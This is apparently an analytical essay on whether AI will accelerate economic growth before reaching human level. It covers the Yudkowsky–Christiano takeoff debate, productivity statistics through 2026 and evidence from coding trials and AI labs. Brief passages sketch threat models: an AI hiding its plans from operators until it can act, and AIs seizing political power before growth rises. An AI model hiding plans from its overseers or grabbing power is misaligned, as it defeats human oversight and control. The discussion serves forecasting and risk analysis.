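Yudkowsky does deny it. He commented on the essay passage by passage, then debated it with Christiano in an online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He first objects to the word "sooner". People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to arrive later, so on the slow path AI's large effects may come later counting from today, and sooner only relative to superintelligence.

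His main objection is to Christiano's second step. He says there is always a slightly worse version, but it may achieve almost nothing. An hour before the first nuclear reactor started a self-sustaining reaction, it was almost able to, but earlier nuclear systems had produced little useful power. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80% slower than their successful aeroplane. He also asks where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's value.

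Yudkowsky adds that the world outside the laboratory also has thresholds. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little if permission to sell it takes years. An AI that could hide 95% of its plans from its operators would have reason to wait, but might act once it could hide all of them. He therefore expects world output to stay on trend until an AI powerful enough to bypass human institutions abruptly ends the world.

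For the years before that, Yudkowsky's forecast matches Jones's "business as usual", and his reasons resemble the weak links in Jones's theory. Steady growth in those years therefore can't refute Yudkowsky, and it should not reassure anyone who finds his argument convincing.

Christiano replied by describing a milestone, an AI system that makes people and AI together twice as good at further AI progress. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. He saw no reason why AI would overtake human researchers only when it could double its abilities in ten seconds, rather than when doubling them took about a year. He argued that if one system could set off an explosion in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and the explosion would have started then.

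Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about where jumps happen. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, broke the earlier trend in computer Go. Christiano attributed such jumps to a large laboratory entering a field that individual programmers had led. He said that once an industry is spending hundreds of billions of dollars, somebody has usually taken the easy steps already. Yudkowsky answered that the decisive system could still be a strange prototype at the edge of a crowded field, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane was in transport.

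AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* helps to explain why both can find examples. It finds that large jumps in an existing trend are rare, but it treats the start of a new trend separately, because any measure that starts at zero must at some point rise above it. The Wright brothers started a new trend in aeroplane flight, though people had long been flying in balloons. Historical evidence therefore supports Christiano's view on broad measures such as world output, but it is less helpful about a narrow ability that no machine has yet had, such as seizing control of a country.

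Yudkowsky presses the example of human evolution hardest. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for usefulness. Yudkowsky answers that it still went from apes to people with a fairly small change in the brain, and that this brought a huge range of abilities at once. Such changes are therefore possible whatever evolution was selecting for, and AI developers might come across one. But this shows only that a jump could happen, and is little evidence about what weaker systems will accomplish first.

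The disagreement can also be put in terms of the chain reaction described earlier, in which each improvement leads to further improvements worth *k* times as much. Yudkowsky points to the enormous gap between a *k* of 0.999 and one of 1.001. But a loop with *k* just below 1 is already powerful, so what people notice beforehand depends on how quickly *k* approaches 1. People will live through a long acceleration if *k* rises from 0.5 to 1 over several years, but they will notice very little beforehand if a single discovery takes it from 0.1 to above 1.

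So far AI has become useful to its developers over several years. In 2021 Christiano thought that Codex, OpenAI's programming system, was not yet useful, but he predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which he expected to speed up coding very significantly. Less than five years later, AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic while still falling well short of human level. Christiano had committed to a forecast, and it was right. Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two, so this outcome counts only slightly against him. But as the compiler shows, heavy use does not prove that the whole field is moving faster. On national output, Yudkowsky's forecast has done at least as well as Christiano's, since US growth is still near its old trend.

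Yudkowsky imagined a case in which he was wrong about output. An AI might persuade voters to open borders and allow more housing, and world output might double in four years before anyone built a more dangerous system. His response was "FINE. SO WHAT", because he expected everyone to die afterwards. He conceded that early acceleration could happen but disputed its importance.

### When every tool counts

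A different objection to Tyler's version of the early-acceleration claim is that no growth data could count against it, so it predicts nothing about growth. He treats people and their machines as one self-improving system and traces its progress back to the first brains. If growth rises, he can say that machines raised it. If growth stays the same, he can say that machines kept it from falling, and if it falls, he can say that it would have fallen further without them.

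Yudkowsky and Christiano ran into the same problem. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's milestone would already be met if a simple program helped design a chip that let researchers finish a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said it would not, because the entire field had to move twice as fast, despite whatever bottlenecks occur in practice. If human gatekeepers always held the field back, he said, "I will have been wrong". He complained that Yudkowsky predicted astonishing events at the end and nothing unusual before them. Yudkowsky warned that after any sudden takeoff, somebody will find an earlier system that seems to have foreshadowed it.

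Tyler could answer the charge by making a similarly specific claim. He would have to say which machines he means, for example AI systems released since 2020 that do mental work people used to do, which would exclude writing and the steam engine. He would also have to choose a measure and say how large a change he expects and how long it should last.

The hardest part is estimating how fast progress would have been without those machines. He would need to make the estimate before seeing the result, because otherwise he could always choose a rate low enough to prove himself right. Jones's Red Queen theory suggests one method. Economists could use pre-AI data to estimate how quickly the yield of research falls, then calculate how much growth the present number of researchers should produce. In the earlier example, if research effort without AI grew by only 3% a year, growth would drift down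 towards 1.5%. If growth stayed at 2% and nothing else had changed, AI would be a good candidate to explain the difference.

With these additions Tyler would have a real forecast, but his chip design example would be weak evidence for it. The example shows that machines help to improve machines, but not that this help makes progress faster.

### A version that could be false

The gradualism objection is strongest as a forecast about the years when people are still needed for some cognitive tasks. On this view, machine intelligence will only keep growth going during those years, as earlier tools did before it. US income per person may grow faster than 2% a year while people adopt the new systems, but growth will then fall back to about 2%, even if the systems keep improving.

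This forecast would be false if growth stayed above 2% for two decades and was faster in the second than in the first. Whether growth rises or falls between the decades is a better test than the size of the first jump. In the example above, a one-off doubling of research effort gives average growth of about 3.4% in the first decade and 2.8% in the second. With the lasting improvement, average growth rises from about 2.2% to 2.5%.

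The forecast could also fail even if the chart of growth rates stayed flat. If the number of human researchers stopped growing and income still rose by 2% a year, AI would be sustaining by itself the growth that earlier tools sustained only with an ever larger research workforce.

Both tests take a decade or more, and machines might reach human level before either is complete. A gradualist who wants an earlier answer can make the same forecast about AI research alone, predicting that AI will not double the field's overall pace, including bottlenecks, while people still do an essential part of the work.

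## What economic evidence would tell the positions apart

The threshold view, the early-acceleration claim and the gradualism objection all allow for ordinary growth at first, so a few years of it would do little to tell them apart. They differ more clearly on how growth changes as machines take over more of the work.

| Position | Output and productivity before human level | Effect of automating more tasks | What would count against it |
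|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold view | Both stay near their old trends | Small until machines do almost every cognitive task, then very large | Years of growth far above trend while people still do essential cognitive work |
| Early-acceleration claim | Both grow faster than they would without AI, first where people use it most | Growth rises along with the share of tasks | Machines do most cognitive tasks, other sources of growth hold up, and growth stays the same |
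| Gradualism objection | Both may grow faster for some years, then return to trend | New automation only maintains the old rate | Growth keeps rising long after most firms have adopted AI |

It is unclear how many tasks machines would have to take over before growth rose sharply. Jones argues that faster growth requires them to take over the vast majority of the weak links. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, finds that standard models predict explosive growth once AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks. If most tasks are enough, growth could explode while people still do essential work, but if AI must be able to do them all, the threshold view is closer to the truth. The review adds that regulation could slow growth by limiting how people develop and use AI, so flat growth might be due to regulation rather than to the machines' limitations.

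Nobody regularly measures the share of tasks that machines do. One possible substitute is the labour share, the share of output that workers receive as pay, which should fall when machines take over their tasks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.7% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. However, Jones and Tonetti cite research showing that the labour share can also rise when machines improve at tasks they already do, because those tasks become cheap and the machines' owners receive less of total income. The labour share could therefore stay steady despite a lot of automation, or fall simply because profits rose.

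Even economists who use similar methods disagree about how much AI will raise productivity growth over the next decade. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated 0.7 points. A boost of either size would count as acceleration if it lasted, but would fit the gradualist position if it faded after ten years.

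### Christiano's four-year test

Christiano wanted a checkable definition of slow takeoff. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes his prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expects the same pattern at lower speeds, such as an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins, because otherwise any four years that included the one-year doubling would pass the test.

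An economy that doubles in four years grows by an average of 19% a year, and one that doubles in eight years grows by 9%. Astral Codex Ten puts the world economy's present doubling time at about 25 years, or just under 3% growth a year. If Christiano is right, growth will average more than six times today's rate for several years before it reaches 100% a year. This is slow only by comparison, since the four-year doubling and the one-year doubling after it could fit into five years.

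AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled within some number of years without having earlier doubled within a period four times as long. It found two. Output doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, probably without having doubled in any earlier 24,000-year period. It doubled again between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. Estimates for such distant periods are very rough. Still, by this test the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff, and a fast takeoff would be the first in 5,000 years.

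Christiano originally gave a fast takeoff a probability of about 30%, and later raised this to between 40% and 50%, mostly for cases close to the boundary.

The test was designed for people who expect output to double within a year at some point. If growth stays at 3% forever, neither doubling happens and the test has no result. The test also leaves out when machines reach human level. Suppose they do so in 2030, companies spend two years building robots and factories, and output then doubles between 2032 and 2036 and again during 2037. Christiano would have been right about the takeoff, but all the acceleration would have come after human level, as the threshold view predicts. To judge the early-acceleration claim with this test, we also need to know when machines reached human level.

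### Smooth progress can reach output suddenly

A fast takeoff by this definition does not require a jump in AI. Suppose that AI adds its output to what people produce, and that the human part of the economy grows by 3% a year. AI's output starts as a negligible part of the total and grows by a constant factor every year.

| Yearly growth factor of AI output | AI's share of output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output in the four years before | Type of takeoff |
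|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 66% | 213% | Slow |
| 3 | 49% | 119% | Slow |
| 4 | 33% | 67% | Fast |
| 10 | 11% | 26% | Fast |

If AI output grows by a factor of more than about 3.2 each year, total output will not double in the four years before it starts to double annually. With tenfold annual growth in AI output, total output grows by only 26% in those four years, and people supply almost half of that growth. The economy would look fairly normal until the last of the four years, even though AI output had been growing at a constant rate throughout.

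Astral Codex Ten gives a similar example using ability instead of output, in which a hypothetical AI's effective IQ triples each year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, but the rise from 66 to 200, which also takes a year, transforms society.

These examples leave out how people and machines depend on each other. If AI needs human help with some tasks, people and AI together produce more than the sum of what each could produce alone, so AI adds to output earlier. The same dependence limits output later, when the human tasks become bottlenecks. Christiano thinks this dependence makes a slow takeoff considerably more likely. Others think it is too weak to matter, because a firm gains so much speed by removing people from a process altogether.

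AI revenue could provide earlier evidence, since it can grow a thousandfold before total output visibly changes. Someone who expects a fast takeoff might think that AI's yearly revenue just before it could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with equal probability for each of the six tenfold increases in that range. If revenue reached $100 billion without a takeoff, that would rule out the lowest four. The odds of a slow takeoff against a fast one should then triple, assuming that a slow takeoff was certain to produce that much revenue.

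Someone who expects the fast takeoff to come from a kind of AI that nobody has built can reject this calculation, because that belief implies nothing about the revenue of today's systems. But if today's kind of AI came to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, it would already have transformed the economy, and the early acceleration view would be right whatever the new kind did afterwards.

### Losing control before growth rises

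Daniel Kokotajlo, corresponding author on the AI Impacts study, argues that people who worry about AI should care about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger, and should not rely on economic output at all. Better AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two might require different abilities and take different amounts of time.

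To raise world growth to, say, 9% a year, companies would have to design, test and build new products, robots and factories, whereas gaining power over a government might take only political skill. A system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might pay for it. In a cold war, rival powers might keep their best systems to themselves, so that the wider economy hardly benefited. Weaker systems could also do lasting damage by making propaganda so effective that societies could no longer agree on how to deal with AI.

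Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and he thinks it was already fairly clear whose institutions and values would spread. World economic growth didn't rise sharply until the 19th century. Conquest could also be much faster than economic change, as when Hernán Cortés took Mexico in two years.

Christiano objected that growth in Europe was already extraordinary by 1700. Estimates of Britain's population imply growth of 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Both rates are low by modern standards, but even 0.14% a year over the 6,000 years to AD 1000 would have multiplied a population more than 4,000 times. The world's population did not grow nearly that much. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened his precedent, but he still thinks that growth, even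 in the leading country, could rise too late to serve as a warning.

His main argument doesn't depend on the precedent, and it is a good reason not to be reassured by flat growth. But it doesn't show that output is a bad measure of the pace of civilisation. People could lose control of their future in a year when the economy, science and medicine were all advancing at their usual speed. That would be a disaster without an acceleration, and the dispute over early acceleration would be irrelevant to it.

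### What a basket of goods hides

Economists calculate output by adding up very different goods, which can hide enormous progress. Suppose people buy a fixed basket of goods that costs $100, and AI makes half of it ten times cheaper. The basket now costs $55, so the same money buys 1.8 times as much. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket costs just over $50, and the same money buys twice as much as it did originally. The technology is a thousand times better in the second case, but measured output is only 10% higher.

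Statistical agencies regularly update their baskets, but this does not remove the problem. When a good becomes very cheap and people don't buy correspondingly more of it, they spend a smaller share of their income on it. Its weight in the total falls, so further improvements hardly affect the total.

Tasks count for less in measured output once machines make them cheap. This is mostly appropriate for measuring living standards, since someone with unlimited free software still has to pay rent. But output could miss most of the increase in what people and machines can do. Davidson's framework for Open Philanthropy partly avoids this problem by keeping each task at its 2020 weight even after machines have made it cheap. However, someone has to judge whether AI "could" do a task that no firm has yet given it.

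### Small accelerations take decades to detect

Growth varies so much from year to year that a small change in the average is hard to detect. Suppose growth typically differs from its average by 1.5 percentage points, and each year is independent of the last. After *n* years, the average is uncertain by about 1.5/√*n* points. A rise has to be roughly twice that large before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

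| Lasting rise in annual growth | Years needed to detect it |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 1 |
| 1 point | 9 |
| 0.5 points | 36 |
| 0.25 points | 144 |

The real waits would be longer, because booms and recessions last for several years and nobody knows the old trend exactly. Detecting a rise also wouldn't show that it will last or that AI caused it.

Many forecasts of acceleration fall near the bottom of this table. Coey summarises the cautious version of Jones and Tonetti's model as predicting output 4% higher by 2040, or 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. The model's futures with and without full automation look alike for about 75 years, so an economist with perfect data in 2060 could not tell which lay ahead.

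### Investment that nobody counts

Firms that adopt a major new technology usually have to retrain staff and reorganise their work before they benefit from it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed how this can distort the statistics, in a pattern they call the productivity J-curve. Syverson explains it in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026).

A hypothetical firm has 100 people who produce 100 units a year. It assigns five of them to redesigning its work around AI, and the other 95 produce 95 units. Statisticians record a 5% fall in productivity. If the five had built an office instead, the statisticians would have counted it as output, but they rarely count a better way of organising a firm. When the redesign is complete some years later, all 100 people return to production and make 110 units a year. Measured productivity rises by nearly 16% from its low point.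 Part of this rise is the return on an investment that the statisticians never recorded.

Measured growth is therefore too low at first and too high afterwards. For earlier technologies, Syverson and his co-authors found that measured growth could stay too low for well over a decade and that the cumulative error could exceed 10%. He concludes that persistently slow measured growth would not show that AI was having no effect.

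The J-curve gives advocates of early acceleration a legitimate reason to expect a delay, but it also makes their claim harder to refute. In a note quoted by Fortune (2026) in February, the economist Torsten Slok wrote, "Maybe there is a J‑curve effect for AI", and added, "Maybe not." The later part of the curve is also a problem for the advocates, because when measured growth rises, some of the rise will be a statistical correction that looks like acceleration even if the true growth rate has not changed.

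### US productivity to late 2026

Syverson estimates that labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. If the higher rate lasted for a decade, output per person would end up about 7% higher than at the earlier rate. This is real progress, but growth is still slower than in the boom of 1995 to 2004, when productivity grew by nearly 3% a year.

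The pickup started in mid-2022, too early for AI to be the main cause. ChatGPT did not yet exist, and spending on AI was small compared with the economy. Syverson notes that many people changed jobs or started businesses after the pandemic, at about the right time to explain the change. In mid-2026, four Federal Reserve economists similarly found that AI's effects on national productivity had been small so far, and that the pickup probably reflected factors that predate the spread of generative AI (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). But they expect large and persistent effects in future.

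The latest figures have not changed this picture much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the first estimate of productivity growth for the year to the third quarter of 2026, and the bureau raised it to 2.4% in December. That 0.3-point revision is about as large as the yearly acceleration in the cautious version of Jones and Tonetti's model. The bureau also raised its estimate for the third quarter from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%, the highest in six years.

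One strong quarter of productivity growth can have many causes. Matthew Martin of the consultancy Oxford Economics told Marketplace, in *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), that firms had invested heavily in equipment and research, and that workers who changed jobs after the pandemic had since stayed put and become better at their work. US productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019. That is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, but so far it is only close to the average of 2.2% since 1947.

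In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the AI productivity take-off was finally visible. *Fortune* reports that he pointed to revised figures showing that employers had added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, not 584,000. If the economy kept growing with fewer workers than statisticians had thought, each worker must have produced more. This is good evidence that productivity rose, but it does not show that AI was the reason. Slok, however, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the biggest technology firms.

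### Comparing industries

If AI raises productivity, it should do so first in the industries that use it most. The clearest candidate is the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (FRED Blog, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) reports that output per worker in the sector grew by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% in the economy as a whole.

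This gap is weak evidence of a recent change, because output per worker in the information sector has grown by an average of 7.68% a year since 2010, compared with 1.22% for the whole economy. Both have recently grown about 1.8 times as fast as their own averages, so the sector has sped up in about the same proportion as the economy. Data centres also complicate the comparison because they produce a great deal with very few staff. When other companies buy more computing, the sector's output per worker can rise even if nobody in it uses AI to work better.

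The sector also employs only 1.8% of workers. Its productivity growth was about six points above its average, which adds 0.1 points to national productivity growth when weighted by employment. Weighting by output would give a larger figure, but one small sector cannot speed up a whole economy unless other sectors use what it makes to improve their work.

Syverson's paper for the Economic Innovation Group compares each sector's contribution to productivity growth in 2019–25 with its contribution in 2007–19. Sectors where more firms had adopted AI by 2025 tended to improve more, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Much of the weakness comes from retail, which improved a lot while using little AI. Without retail, the relationship is more than twice as strong. Syverson warns against relying on this, because removing the sector that fits a pattern worst makes the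 pattern look stronger.

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) divide industries into three groups by how much AI could affect them. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services. But the trends in all three groups have been fairly consistent, with no break when generative AI arrived. Soto and colleagues suggest that gains on single tasks, such as the faster coding found in trials with programmers, may disappear when something else in the firm delays the work.

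Shallow use is another likely reason. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. If those firms produced 18% of output and AI had made each of them 5% more productive, national output would be only 0.9% higher. Adopters tend to be larger than other firms, which would raise this figure, but many hardly use the technology. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American executives, found adoption "widespread but shallow".

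The executives in that survey reported larger gains than the researchers could measure. They may be overestimating what AI does for them, or the benefits may not have reached their sales yet. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, although the effect is unclear in national data. Managers have an incentive to tell investors that an expensive project is working. But researchers at the San Francisco Fed, quoted in Fortune (May 2026), see a parallel with the mid-1990s, when a productivity boom had begun but did not yet show in the data.

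Together, these findings favour the gradualism objection for the period up to 2026, but only weakly, because the national figures for 2026 would probably look much the same even if AI were going to raise growth in the 2030s.

### Why building data centres proves little

US output grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate, up from 2.2% in the second. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%. These figures do not by themselves prove that AI is speeding up the economy, though someone could easily read them that way.

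Output includes everything a country produces, whether or not it turns out to be useful. If a company spends $10 billion on a US data centre, including $6 billion on imported equipment, the project adds $4 billion to US output, even if the building then stands empty. Output growth from such projects reflects investment in AI, while the early-acceleration claim is about the effects of using it.

Such spending also has to keep rising to keep adding to growth. If data-centre construction goes from 1% of output to 2% in one year, it adds about one percentage point to growth that year. If it then stays at 2%, it adds nothing extra, and if it falls back to 1%, it takes a point off. A building boom therefore raises growth only temporarily, unless the finished data centres make other work more productive.

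The boom also uses resources that people could have used elsewhere. Rainey reports that investment in housing fell at a rate of 3.3% as data centres displaced home building, and that imports of computer chips held back growth. Soto and colleagues found that AI's estimated net contribution varied greatly from quarter to quarter, because imports often offset much of the investment. AI was also not the only source of growth, since consumer spending rose at a rate of 3.8%.

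The spending still shows that investors with a great deal to lose expect AI to become much more useful. It also pays for the computing that companies need to train and run better systems, so it could become part of a loop in which revenue from AI funds further improvements. But investors have been wrong about new technologies before, and evidence of the loop would have to come from what the systems accomplish.

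### Which observations would be decisive, and when

The Bureau of Labor Statistics will publish its next productivity figures on 4 February 2027. Another quarter of 4.9% growth would be striking, but it could not show whether productivity growth had risen lastingly or only for a year.

A more informative sign could appear within a few years. Soto and colleagues propose watching for a widening gap in productivity growth between the industries most exposed to AI and the rest. To be convincing, the gap would have to open after firms adopted AI, be largest where they used it most, and remain when researchers left out data centres. Such a gap would show that AI has a substantial effect on productivity, which the national figures do not yet show. It would not rule out a level gain, because light bulbs and computers must have opened similar gaps for a time.

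Very fast growth would settle much more. If world output grew by 9% a year for five years, it would be about a third larger than on its old 3% trend. No invention of the past 150 years has produced a comparable gain, though a gradualist could still call it a one-off. If it happened while people still did essential cognitive work, it would refute the gradualism objection for practical purposes and be strong evidence against the threshold view too. If such growth began in 2027, the matter would be fairly clear by 2032.

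Evidence against early acceleration would take longer to collect. Growth would have to stay at its old rate even after machines were doing a large share of today's cognitive tasks in firms that had reorganised around them. Economists would also have to check that a decline in other sources of growth, such as the number of human researchers, was not hiding AI's contribution. The J-curve could explain disappointing figures for ten or fifteen years after widespread adoption, but by about 2040 that explanation would be becoming less plausible.

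The main test of the threshold view can come only after machines reach human level. If growth then stayed at 2% a year for several decades, the view would be wrong about the economy, though its defenders might first blame regulation or the time it takes to build robots. If growth instead rose steeply within a few years, economists could use earlier growth figures to measure how much of the rise came before machines reached human level.

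Growth figures can settle the dispute within a decade only if AI's effect is very large. If AI permanently raises growth by half a percentage point starting in 2026, the change will be hard to distinguish from chance until the 2060s.

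## Evidence from software, AI research and mathematics

Programmers, AI researchers and mathematicians took up AI early and use it heavily. If AI speeds up progress anywhere, the effect should appear in their fields long before it appears in national output. AI can speed up a task, such as fixing a bug; a worker, who then gets more done in a month; or a whole field, so that one year brings as much progress as two used to. The early-acceleration claim requires a gain for the whole field, but gains often shrink from one level to the next. A programmer who writes code in a tenth of the time may spend most of the saved hours checking it, and a company full of faster programmers may run out of good ideas for products.

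### Trials with programmers

In early 2025, METR paid 16 experienced programmers to work on open-source projects they knew well. They listed 246 tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Even afterwards, the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

The AI tools of that time are long out of date, so the 19% figure is now of historical interest. The gap between the programmers' perceived and measured speed still matters, because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own speed.

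METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that write and run code on their own. The trial included 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and the new recruits 4% less. The uncertainty ranges for both groups included the possibility that AI made no difference.

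METR called these data unreliable, mainly because many programmers would no longer work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Programmers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

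METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial found, but nobody can tell from these data how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a 6% speed-up across the whole sample and 25% for the programmer who gained most. If half of the relevant work was missing from the sample and resembled the most favourable cases in it, the average would be about 20%. But the missing tasks may not resemble anything in the sample, and could include jobs that shrink from 20 hours to two, a tenfold speed-up.

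The refusals show how much programmers value AI, but not how much faster it makes them, since the programmers in the first trial liked tools that slowed them down. Both trials measured single tasks, so they could not show whether people now produce better software or whether the field advances faster.

The available figures for the field as a whole mostly measure activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a mid-2026 article, reports that programmers made roughly a billion commits (recorded changes to code) on GitHub in 2025. By mid-2026, programmers and their AI agents were making 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year, though few people would say that software was improving 14 times as fast.

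### AI at work inside Anthropic

AI companies have the best data on whether AI speeds up AI research, and an obvious interest in the answer. Anthropic says its engineers added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain, because counting lines measures quantity, not quality.

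The count has since become even harder to interpret. By the third quarter it had passed 45 times the 2024 level, according to a company filing that Infobae describes in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Engineers are very unlikely to have become more than five times as productive within three months.

By Amdahl's law, if coding took half of an engineer's time, even instant coding would only double what the engineer achieves. If engineers produce eight or 45 times as much code, either the extra code can replace some of their other work or much of that code adds little.

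The main evidence on workers' output is a poll from March 2026. Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them.

The poll covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway, so it excluded work that staff take on because AI has made it easy. The value of that extra work is hard to estimate. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend that long on those errors, so the fixes were useful but worth less than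 four years of an engineer's time.

In September, Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its work records and internal messages for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had taken it over. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator on over 90% of the work, but no part that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

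A model rated its own role here, and its ratings measure who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Generous ratings would not easily explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months unless they became much more generous over that period. The rise is also far faster than the 1.7% a year at which machines have taken over human tasks in US private business.

### Who chooses the experiments

Most of the work humans still do is judging which problems matter, which experiments to run and which results to trust. If AI couldn't do any of this, human judgement would remain a weak link in AI research. Several experiments have tested how well AI makes these judgements.

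Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models only what had happened before each moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whose next step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. But in 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

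*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) made a fairer comparison. It gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to 24 recruited experts and to AI models. The models designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran every experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as the best human attempt on each task. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Computing for experiments is expensive, so using it efficiently could speed up research even if people did all the coding.

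The models did not have to decide what was worth researching in either test. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules for a project on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. Claude agents then closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined working time and $18,000 of computing. But the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

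People also have to keep up with what the machines produce. Anthropic says human code review has become a new bottleneck, and its staff now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Faster workers have therefore not made the whole company faster by the same amount.

### Whether AI progress has sped up

The best-known measure of AI progress is the length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's original paper (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 3 could manage software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks of 12 hours.

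Anthropic now puts the doubling time at roughly four months, and *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of models from 2024 and 2025, puts it at about three and a half. Doubling every seven months multiplies task length by 3.3 in a year, while doubling every four months multiplies it by eight. By this measure, AI progress has accelerated.

The measure covers only programming and similar work, on which AI companies concentrate, but a broader one shows much the same trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures fit a similar pattern, and the fourth shows no acceleration.

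The timing of the speed-up is evidence against crediting AI. It came in 2024, when AI agents were not yet good enough to help much with research, and it coincided with the first reasoning models. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer, a method that people invented. Progress can evidently double in speed without much help from AI, so a later doubling doesn't prove that AI caused it.

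Progress on tests may also exaggerate progress in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. He compares estimates based on METR's tests with internal data from OpenAI and Google, including the data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). For the same models, the estimate from METR's tests is 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

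The tasks themselves may explain part of this gap. Real requests are often vague and sometimes impossible, which makes an 80% success rate very hard to reach. OpenAI's agents do better by a more lenient standard. Udinmwen reports that they finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

A constant gap would not matter for acceleration, because a measure can be 33 times too high and still show the right growth rate. Naam's more damaging finding is that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, the tasks that agents could complete reliably at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the charts predict. This is only four months of data from one company, but it is a good reason not to extrapolate from the test results to ordinary work. METR has similar concerns about its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,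 2026) also says in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

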